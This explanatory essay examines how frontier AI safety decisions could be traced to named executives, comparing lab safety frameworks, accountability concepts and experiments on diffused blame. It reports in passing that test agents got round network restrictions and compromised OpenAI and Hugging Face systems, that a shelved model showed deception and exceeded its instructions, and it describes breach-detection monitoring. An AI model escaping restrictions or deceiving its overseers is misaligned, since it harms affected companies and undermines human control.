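# Tracing frontier AI safety decisions to named executives

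## What does it mean to trace a safety decision to a named executive?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, also run such labs. The frontier's boundary is partly conventional. Some laws set it at a certain amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows those legal thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework instead uses OpenAI's own definitions of severe risk. The Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, are safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a lab tests for severe risks and who decides what to do about them.

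Labs must repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough for the next step. Tracing such a decision to a named executive means starting from what the company did and identifying the senior officer accountable for it, by name and not only by title or committee seat. The usual means would be a decision record, written before the decision takes effect, that states who made the decision, the evidence for it, the objections to it and the conditions attached.

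### What labs decide before release

A safety decision is a choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to accept a known risk from it. Release gets the attention, but it comes late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made several safety decisions before deciding what customers would get. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company's largest planned run of that kind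 stayed on hold. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to businesses only, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had seen high levels of deception and a model willing to exceed its instructions without checking back.

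Allowing internal use of a model is a separate decision from releasing it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test report that accompanies the model, Anthropic said that it had for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to wide internal use, which it did on 24 February 2026. It was worried about what an early version might do to the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic later limited access to a small number of partners, after tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a long-running model but had to pause access after that use revealed failures its pre-deployment tests had missed, as it explained in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

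*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run their internal models with fewer safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and some can write to experimental code or launch training runs. Because these models help build their successors, this year's decisions about internal use shape which products exist next year. Nobody outside the company can probe an internal model the way users, researchers and rivals probe a public one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than on external release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how long internal models run without human steering and what share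 of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, both of which result from somebody's decisions.

Some choices further down are so small that nobody may think of them as decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a named person for every consequential decision and calls release the last of potentially hundreds. The earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. In one damaging example it gives, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

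An executive cannot take every such decision in person. OpenAI's new monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This delegates the authority to decide, and may or may not delegate responsibility as well. Here it makes sense to trace the rule itself, by identifying who set the 30-minute limit, who chose those teams, and who accepted the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work consumes.

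Someone also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a lab has applied its safeguards. Anthropic judged the danger from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, to be very low for Mythos Preview but higher than for earlier models. In its compliance documents, the company counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, as catastrophic, so accepting even a small increase in risk is a substantial responsibility. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on what the tests meant for its risk analysis. Anthropic wrote "we decided" about the limited release itself, which doesn't identify who made the decision.

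### Authority, answerability, liability and blame

The question "who was responsible?" can have several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. A slightly different division is more useful for decisions inside a company.

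Authority is the power to make a decision take effect. Someone who can only warn, advise or ask for a delay does not have it, however senior they are.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision afterwards. It is one part of accountability, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a board of directors. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word answerability only for the first step, the explaining. Answerability can exist without a penalty, though Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the name on a record is only for show if the record can't change anything.

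Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to damages, and often only the company faces it. Tsetis (2026) complains in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that an AI executive can face personal consequences for misstating revenue to investors but runs no personal legal risk for making a dangerous decision about a model. Tsetis is an investor in Anthropic and xAI who used to run a food-supplement company.

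Moral blame is the judgement that a person did wrong. Philosophers commonly hold that it is justified only if the person had some control over what happened and either knew about it or should have known.

Authority, liability, answerability and blame can easily fall on different people. Suppose a ferry sinks because of a cracked hull plate. The port manager who cleared it to sail had authority but none of the other three, because she relied on a certificate that a contractor had forged and died before anyone could question her. The owner, who lives abroad and knew nothing about the problem, is not to blame but is liable, and must compensate the families under a law that requires no proof of fault. A chief executive who joined after the sinking has to explain the sailing to a public inquiry, and so is answerable for a decision she did not make. A deckhand who noticed the crack but kept quiet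 to avoid losing his weekend deserves blame, although he could not have kept the ferry in port and no statute required him to speak.

Labs already provide a kind of answerability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman, the chief executive, supported the August pause on X, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But someone who explains a decision in public did not necessarily make it, and the company's own statement on the pause is written as "we" and credited to "OpenAI".

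### An invented release

In this invented case, a lab's rule allows at most 1 of 40 test attacks to get past a new model's cyber safeguard, the filter that should stop it from helping with hacking. In the final tests, 3 get past. The evaluation lead reports the result, and the safety committee recommends a week's delay. The head of product points out that a rival is about to launch. The model ships on time, and no document records who decided to release it.

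Going ahead may have been defensible. Three in 40 is 7.5 per cent, against a limit of 2.5, but the sample is small: a safeguard with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5 per cent would let through three or more of 40 independent attacks about 8 per cent of the time. Somebody may have weighed that against losing a week. But the lab's rule applied to the observed count, which was over the limit.

An override is a decision to go ahead despite a recorded warning or a recommendation to stop. In this case, the override can't be attributed to anyone. The evaluation lead reported the test results but had no power to do more, and the committee could only make recommendations. The head of product made an argument, which counts as a decision only if everyone in the room took it as one. The chief executive may have heard about the three attacks, or only about the launch date. Nobody may have decided anything,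 and the launch may have gone ahead simply because no one with the power to change the date did so.

If criminals later use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the victims can sue the company and an inquiry can demand an explanation from it. Blaming individuals is harder, because blame depends on who had control and knowledge, and nobody wrote that down. With a record of the release, the inquiry would know whom to question, though the record would not prove that anyone did wrong.

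### The case for a name, and two objections

One argument for naming an executive is deterrence. A head of product who has to sign for three successful attacks will probably examine them for longer. Tsetis, who spent almost a decade legally responsible for products that people swallowed, adds that personal exposure makes leaders worry about dangers missing from the checklist, want bad news before managers soften it, and refuse more readily when money is at stake. After a failure, reviewers who know who made the decision can also find out what that person had seen, which warnings reached them and how they responded to each, then fix the step that went wrong. In the OpenAI incident, for example, they would want to trace the May warning signs from the engineers who noticed them to whoever could have acted.

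One objection to naming executives is that it could encourage defensive decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour naming, concede that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, and they cite the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An officer at a lab might delay a useful model for tests that add nothing, or copy whatever rivals do. This is a chilling effect, in which fear of a penalty discourages candour or sensible risk-taking. Naming one person can also be unfair, because a complex failure does not always trace to one decision or one person, and an organisation under pressure may be glad to have someone to blame.

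The other objection is that a document proving who made a decision can also be used as evidence against that person, which gives them a reason to leave out detail or make sure the document is never written. In the invented case, the evaluation lead might telephone instead of writing, the committee might stop taking minutes, and staff might skip the awkward test next time. Outsiders would then know less than they did before anyone asked for names. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder form of this problem with disclosure. They note that summaries can limit the damage to a company's reputation but cannot remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they find. They answer that companies benefit from identifying worrying practices early, but an executive who could face a personal penalty might weigh this differently.

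### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Safety decisions have become more consequential, and outsiders will soon start asking for evidence of them. Within one summer, a lab's test agents broke into another company's systems, the same lab put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether they needed to slow down. In September, leaders of the biggest labs said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month. It provides for internal controls, external auditors and board committees, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies have since accepted deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model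 safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives as 31 December for hiring an auditor and forming a team to monitor model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and, as an aim, a compliance review by an independent board committee. Auditors and directors will find it hard to judge whether a control worked if they don't know whose job it was to apply it.

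## Who decides to release a model at frontier labs today?

On paper, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta leave the decision to councils or executives described only by function, while xAI assigns owners to particular risks. All these companies identify people by role, and some roles are much easier than others to match to a name. Outsiders can look up who ran OpenAI on a given day, but not who sat on a "leadership team".

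### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 8 July and was still the latest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. The policy centres on the Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak points. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

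The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision after it is made. Anthropic created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to help keep the company to its public mission. Amodei and the officer must promptly send both bodies their decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves, rather than leaving approval to the two officials, when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In Anthropic's use of the term, this is an argument that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but that its particular model adds little because rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so the officer may be the first to decide whether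 the argument played a major role, and therefore whether the officer's own approval is enough.

Who makes these judgements matters more than it used to. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the original 2023 policy matched safeguards to levels of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. An outsider could in principle compare the company's conduct with that rule without knowing who made the decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone, because if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace. The new policy also favours a strong argument for safety over a fixed list of controls. That may well be a better way to handle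 a technology that changes every few months, but it relies on someone to judge whether the argument is convincing.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It must publish a separate analysis for a public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, the deadline is 30 days after the company recognises this. If Anthropic deployed such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring a public account of an individual decision, and the account comes after the deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't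 require Anthropic to publish those approvals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. Another section contains Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Nobody can hold Claude accountable for that review, whatever its value as analysis.

At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the unredacted report, so insiders could notice if the public version were misleading. Anthropic must disclose that it has removed something and try to give a brief reason. One permitted reason is individuals' privacy, which could cover the names of people who took part in a decision.

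Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report if the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could establish whether both officials approved a Risk Report, but not whether they should have approved it.

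Neither the policy nor its list of duties names the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trade website AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in the post when Anthropic revised the policy after its first year. To work out who approved a report in 2026, an outsider has to rely on an announcement like this, which may be out of date.

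Anthropic's board could overrule Amodei, since a chief executive answers to the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November for the company's planned public share sale, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. If Kaplan still holds the safety post, both people who approve a Risk Report co-own that company, so the second approval is less independent than their two titles imply.

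Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Other shareholders would struggle to enforce the Trust's powers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of a defined class of votes for a full year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that stake throughout the case. Sharma, who sits on international AI standards and risk groups, considers the approvals in the scaling policy substantive safeguards, but asks who ensures that the company obtains them before going ahead.

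Sharma also describes the same filing's account of individual releases. A group called the Frontier Red Team first analyses whether a model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold it, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process. "Helps oversee" could mean anything from reading a summary to stopping a launch.

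### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides release decisions among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. An appendix narrows "leadership" to the chief executive or a person he designates, who makes the final choice to deploy and accepts any residual risk. The appendix also allows the board to reverse that choice.

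So under the framework, the decision is Sam Altman's unless he has delegated it. An outsider can't tell from the framework when he has done so or to whom.

In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave the board committee "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This gives the committee real power over a release if it learns of a concern in time. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's nonprofit side, which should give it some distance from sales targets.

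The company's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility names no individuals. OpenAI makes one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The only people the section mentions are the Irish company's directors, who as a group oversee risk for EU purposes. Any further detail about who approves a deployment is in the appendix of the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework therefore makes it fairly clear which company a regulator should pursue, but is much less help in working out who had the authority to stop a launch.

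The governance framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The justification draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, from outside experts. This covers much of what a decision record needs, but OpenAI doesn't have to name the person who accepted the risk or record any objections that person rejected. The key sentence is in the passive voice, stating that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels.

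OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. It does not commit to publishing the written justification or the advisory group's recommendation. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. A decision to let staff use a powerful model for months before launch could therefore be less well documented than the launch itself.

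The two companies also have different procedures for changing their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, several officers can propose changes to the governance framework, including the general counsel, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness. The legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the board committee and the Irish directors "for oversight". OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. This difference matters even when no release is pending, because whoever controls the rules can make a future decision easier to approve.

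Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when the company declared Astra its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, its most serious classification so far.

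### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025 contain less detail on governance. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. General release can follow only after an "appropriate" corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. Outsiders can't tell from the framework who sits on these councils or which one would handle a given model.

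Microsoft comes closer to making individuals responsible. Staff submit an assessment of a model's capabilities and a deployment recommendation to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Staff must argue in the recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so whoever approves it also accepts that risk. Readers can't tell from the public framework whether an officer has delegated a decision.

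At Meta, research and product teams review the residual risk, with specialists from other fields joining as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more information or requires further safeguards. The process is broadly similar to OpenAI's, in that more senior people decide after the review, but the term "leadership team" does not specify how many people are on it.

xAI took a different approach in its risk management framework of August 2025. It provided for risk owners, people responsible for reducing particular dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control. It also set numerical conditions for deployment: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, for example. A number can make an approval look automatic when it isn't. Someone chose 1 in 20, someone chose the queries, and someone has to decide what to do about a model that answers 1 in 19. The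 owner of a risk might do all of this or none of it. The takeover by SpaceX may have changed the assignments as well.

| Lab and framework date | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | How the framework identifies the decider | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In-house experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board. It and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Two roles | Risk Report, public with redactions |
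| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board, whose safety committee can delay a release | One role, with delegation | Written justification, with no commitment to publish it. Public system card |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Not set out | Examples of councils | Safety case |
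| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Not set out | A group of roles, with delegation | Capability assessment and recommendation |
| Meta, 2025 | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Not set out | A group | Residual risk assessment |
| xAI, 2025 | Not set out | Not set out. Risk owners handle particular dangers | Not set out | Owners by type of risk | Test results against numerical limits |

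### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. Those on decision-making included whether each key risk has a clearly defined owner and whether the company has a protocol for deciding to go ahead or stop.

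Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The researchers also calculated that a company could score 52 per cent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Part of the gap would therefore be easy to close, since the wording already exists in some competitor's framework. Nearly half of the marks were for practices that none of the twelve companies had fully put in writing.

These grades assess only written policy, so a lab can get credit for naming a risk owner whom staff ignore, but none for an unwritten practice of stopping launches. The overall scores also cover dozens of matters besides decision-making, so a company's 35 per cent doesn't measure how easily an outsider could find out who approved a model. The individual scores are somewhat dated for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, and for OpenAI, which has since published its governance framework. Events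 at the two labs in 2026 are a better test of how the written roles work in practice.

### What outsiders could learn in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which advised on release decisions, assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On 17 August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this the next day, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

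The two sides disagree about whether there is still a team, but they agree that different senior people handle different risks. That could make responsibility clearer. If one person owns biological risk, an investigator knows whom to ask about a biological test. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model only just passes on several risks at once, because each owner can truthfully report that their own part was acceptable. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the whole model, so the change may matter less than the headlines suggested, provided that the group still gets the evidence the old team assembled.

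Constantin notes that before this dispute, OpenAI had not named the executive to whom the work reported. Outsiders learned who it was because a newspaper published a story that the company wanted to correct. The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention a head of preparedness, although OpenAI's governance framework lists that post among those that can propose changes.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a month later is good evidence that somebody at the company can stop a model when stopping is expensive, but weaker evidence of who that is. The advisory group may have recommended against release and Altman may have agreed. Jain may have made the decision herself under authority he had delegated to her, or the board committee may have used its power to delay. Jain's public explanation fits all three possibilities, and an investigator would want to question different people in each case.

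It isn't clear which of OpenAI's procedures applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework concentrates on dangerous capabilities, whereas the model's faults, deception and overreach, were behavioural. The governance framework does cover deception, under loss of control, but OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers there as exploratory. The company may simply have judged the model not good enough to sell, in which case the formal safety process might have played little part. OpenAI's November account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised by stages and safeguards: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, then protections against misuse after release. That is a sensible way to explain how the company controls a model, but it doesn't help a reader identify who cancelled one.

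Classifying the original Astra was also a safety decision, because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model rated "Critical" even during development. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its first conclusion about the model "last night", but did not say who had reached it.

Anthropic provided a clearer case on 30 November. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the pause in an essay on his own website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He will clearly have to defend the decision, but his authorship doesn't establish whether the Responsible Scaling Officer agreed or the board discussed it first. The scaling policy wouldn't have required special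 approval from the board and the Trust, because that approval is for going ahead on the strength of a marginal risk argument. Anthropic made explicit in April that it can pause whenever it thinks fit.

Jain, Altman and Amodei all publicly explained decisions to hold something back. This is too small a sample to prove much, and a delay needs more public explanation than a launch that goes to plan. Still, it is easier for an executive to take public responsibility for holding back than for a release, and an inquiry after an accident would be examining a decision to release. Sharma wants companies to identify the person who authorises any override, and to record the reasons, before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later. None of the decisions that Jain, Altman and Amodei explained would have tested that rule, because in each case the company held back.

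## How do companies blur who made a decision?

Releasing a model takes work from many people, and after an accident each of them can blame the others. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

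Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time, asking whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He disliked blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew or could have changed. He also disliked blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who pushed for a bad policy like the one who argued against it. He gave little weight to the plea that somebody else would have done the same, since a person who signs an order helps to cause what follows even if a colleague would otherwise have signed it.

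Judging people one at a time requires evidence about each of them, and several ordinary business habits keep that evidence from ever existing.

### How a decision loses its owner

A committee of specialists that only makes recommendations can improve a chief executive's decisions if both use their own judgment. But the chief executive may approve whatever arrives because the experts have examined it, while the experts let doubtful cases through because the chief executive makes the final decision. After an accident, the committee can truthfully say that it never approved anything, and the chief executive that he followed expert advice. Neither is a complete excuse on Thompson's approach, because advisers help to cause a decision if they can foresee that someone will act on their recommendation.

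Companies can also treat silence as approval. Suppose a product manager emails eight colleagues to say that a model will launch on Monday unless someone objects by Friday. Nobody replies. Two of them agree with the plan, one is on holiday, three assume that the security team has checked it, and two have doubts but expect someone better informed to object. The manager has what looks like eight approvals, though only two people agreed. If the launch had required a reply from all eight, the two with doubts might have raised them.

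Delegation causes confusion when nobody writes down what authority changed hands. A head of research who tells a deputy to "handle" a training run may mean that the deputy can cancel it, or only that the deputy should keep it on schedule. They may not discover the misunderstanding until something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time. They include delegation to AI agents, which may keep following an order after whoever issued it has moved on to other work.

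When a company splits a large decision into small ones, it can become unclear who made it. A lab might let 50 employees use a new model, then 500, then the whole company, then a few partners and finally the public. At each stage people naturally ask whether the next step is much riskier than the last, and it seldom is. Nobody has to ask whether the total risk is acceptable. Gradual release has safety benefits, since problems can emerge while the model has few users, but somebody still needs to be responsible for the total risk.

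Oral instructions leave even less of a record. In the early 1980s, the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed 143 managers at American companies, including a chemical firm and a textile firm. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), he described bosses who avoided giving detailed orders. A boss would ask for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem, then keep sending the subordinate away to improve it until the plan matched what the boss had wanted. The boss got the plan without ordering it or learning exactly what it would take to carry out. Jackall found that superiors left the details to subordinates but received the credit. Such hints work better in conversation than by email, and lawyers reinforce the habit when they advise executives to write less.

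Jackall also found that successful managers could win promotion before the damage from their mistakes showed. The blame then fell on whoever held the job by then.

Managers often soften bad news as they pass it up to executives. In the invented release described earlier, 3 of 40 attacks got past a safeguard when the limit was 1. The evaluation lead might report that result. Her manager, knowing the sample is small, writes "slightly above target". The next summary covers twelve tests and describes the safeguards as "broadly on track". Each version is defensible given the one before it, and a chief executive who reads only the last can honestly say that nobody mentioned a breach of the limit. The managers Jackall studied had good reason to soften reports like this, because their careers depended on their bosses' goodwill.

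Organisations can also obscure responsibility by handing a decision to a policy or process. The people it harms can then complain only to someone with no power to change it. Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, calls this an "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In one of his examples, staff of the Dutch airline KLM put 440 squirrels through an industrial shredder at Schiphol airport in 1999, because the animals had arrived without the right papers and the government had ordered their destruction. The staff were obeying the airline, which was obeying a ministry whose officials presumably hadn't considered live squirrels when they wrote the rule. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, an engineer who must release any model that passes a fixed test isn't accountable for the release, and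 an investigator should look for whoever chose the test.

### Accident or design?

Most of this can happen without bad intent. Davies thinks accountability sinks usually grow without anyone designing them, because no executive could absorb all the information a large organisation produces. Specialisation has a similar effect. An expert on biological weapons can't judge whether a network is secure, and has to trust a colleague who can. The managers Jackall studied were also mostly adapting to a reward system they hadn't created.

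An arrangement that nobody planned can still suit the people at the top, who then have little reason to fix it. This is probably more common than outright concealment and, once someone has pointed out the problem, more blameworthy than simple confusion.

Deliberate blurring is hard to prove, but a sudden change of habit is one sign of it. A team that normally writes everything down might discuss one awkward subject only by phone, or an executive might stop attending the meeting where bad results appear. A manager might ask for a memo to be reworded when no facts have changed. But an engineer who fails to document a decision during an overnight outage is probably just busy. Intent matters a great deal for blame but less for prevention, because writing down who decides helps in either case. People who blurred a decision on purpose, however, will look for a way around the rule.

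### Delegation and group decisions in the laboratory

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) tested whether delegating a choice changes what people do. They ran three experiments based on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Some players made the division themselves in each round, while others hired agents to do it and could switch agents between rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the division, and in many cases close to nothing. Players could get a selfish division without asking for one, by continuing to hire agents who made it, and this gave agents who wanted to be hired a reason to oblige. Hamman and colleagues suggest that both sides can then feel innocent, the player for only hiring an agent and the agent for only doing the job.

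In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whether delegating an unfair choice shifts the punishment for it. In their four-player game, player A could choose an equal division, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the other two 1 each. A could also let B choose. One of the other two players could then spend a point to deduct up to 7 points from those responsible. When A chose the unfair division, A received most of the punishment. When A delegated and B chose it, B received most of the punishment and A was punished much less, although everyone knew A had delegated. Players seem to have anticipated this, since more than half of A players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with fewer than one in five when it wasn't.

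Delegating a decision can reduce blame even when the person who receives it has little power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Oexl and Grossman let the intermediary choose only between two unfair divisions. Players who delegated to the intermediary still received less punishment than those who made an unfair choice themselves.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied groups in which no individual's choice seems to matter. Participants could accept money and let a mouse die, or refuse it and save the mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone, and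 the difference depended largely on whether they believed their own choice would change the outcome. A second experiment using charity instead of mice produced the same pattern.

Arithmetic helps explain the result. If each of the other seven members has a 50% chance of refusing the money, your refusal saves the mice once in 128 cases. Even if that chance is 90%, your refusal saves them less than half the time.

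These games leave out much of what an executive faces. The participants were mostly students, playing anonymously for small sums, and they knew exactly what harm each option would do. An executive who approves a model deals with uncertain harm that may be years away, has a career and reputation to protect, and may delegate because the deputy knows more. The size of the effects in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to their size in a company.

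The direction of the effects probably carries over better, but even that depends on how a company arranges its decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher's punishers could see who had delegated to whom, and they still went easier on the person who delegated. People outside an AI company usually can't see who delegated, so blame might shift more easily than it did in the experiment. Naming someone could also backfire if the document names the deputy but not the executive who chose the deputy.

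The group result depends on the rule for combining votes. In Falk's groups, one yes was enough to cause the harm, so a single refusal usually achieved nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the opposite rule at rocket launches. Every station is asked in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket, so nobody can claim that their objection would have been pointless.

### The Deployment Safety Board dispute

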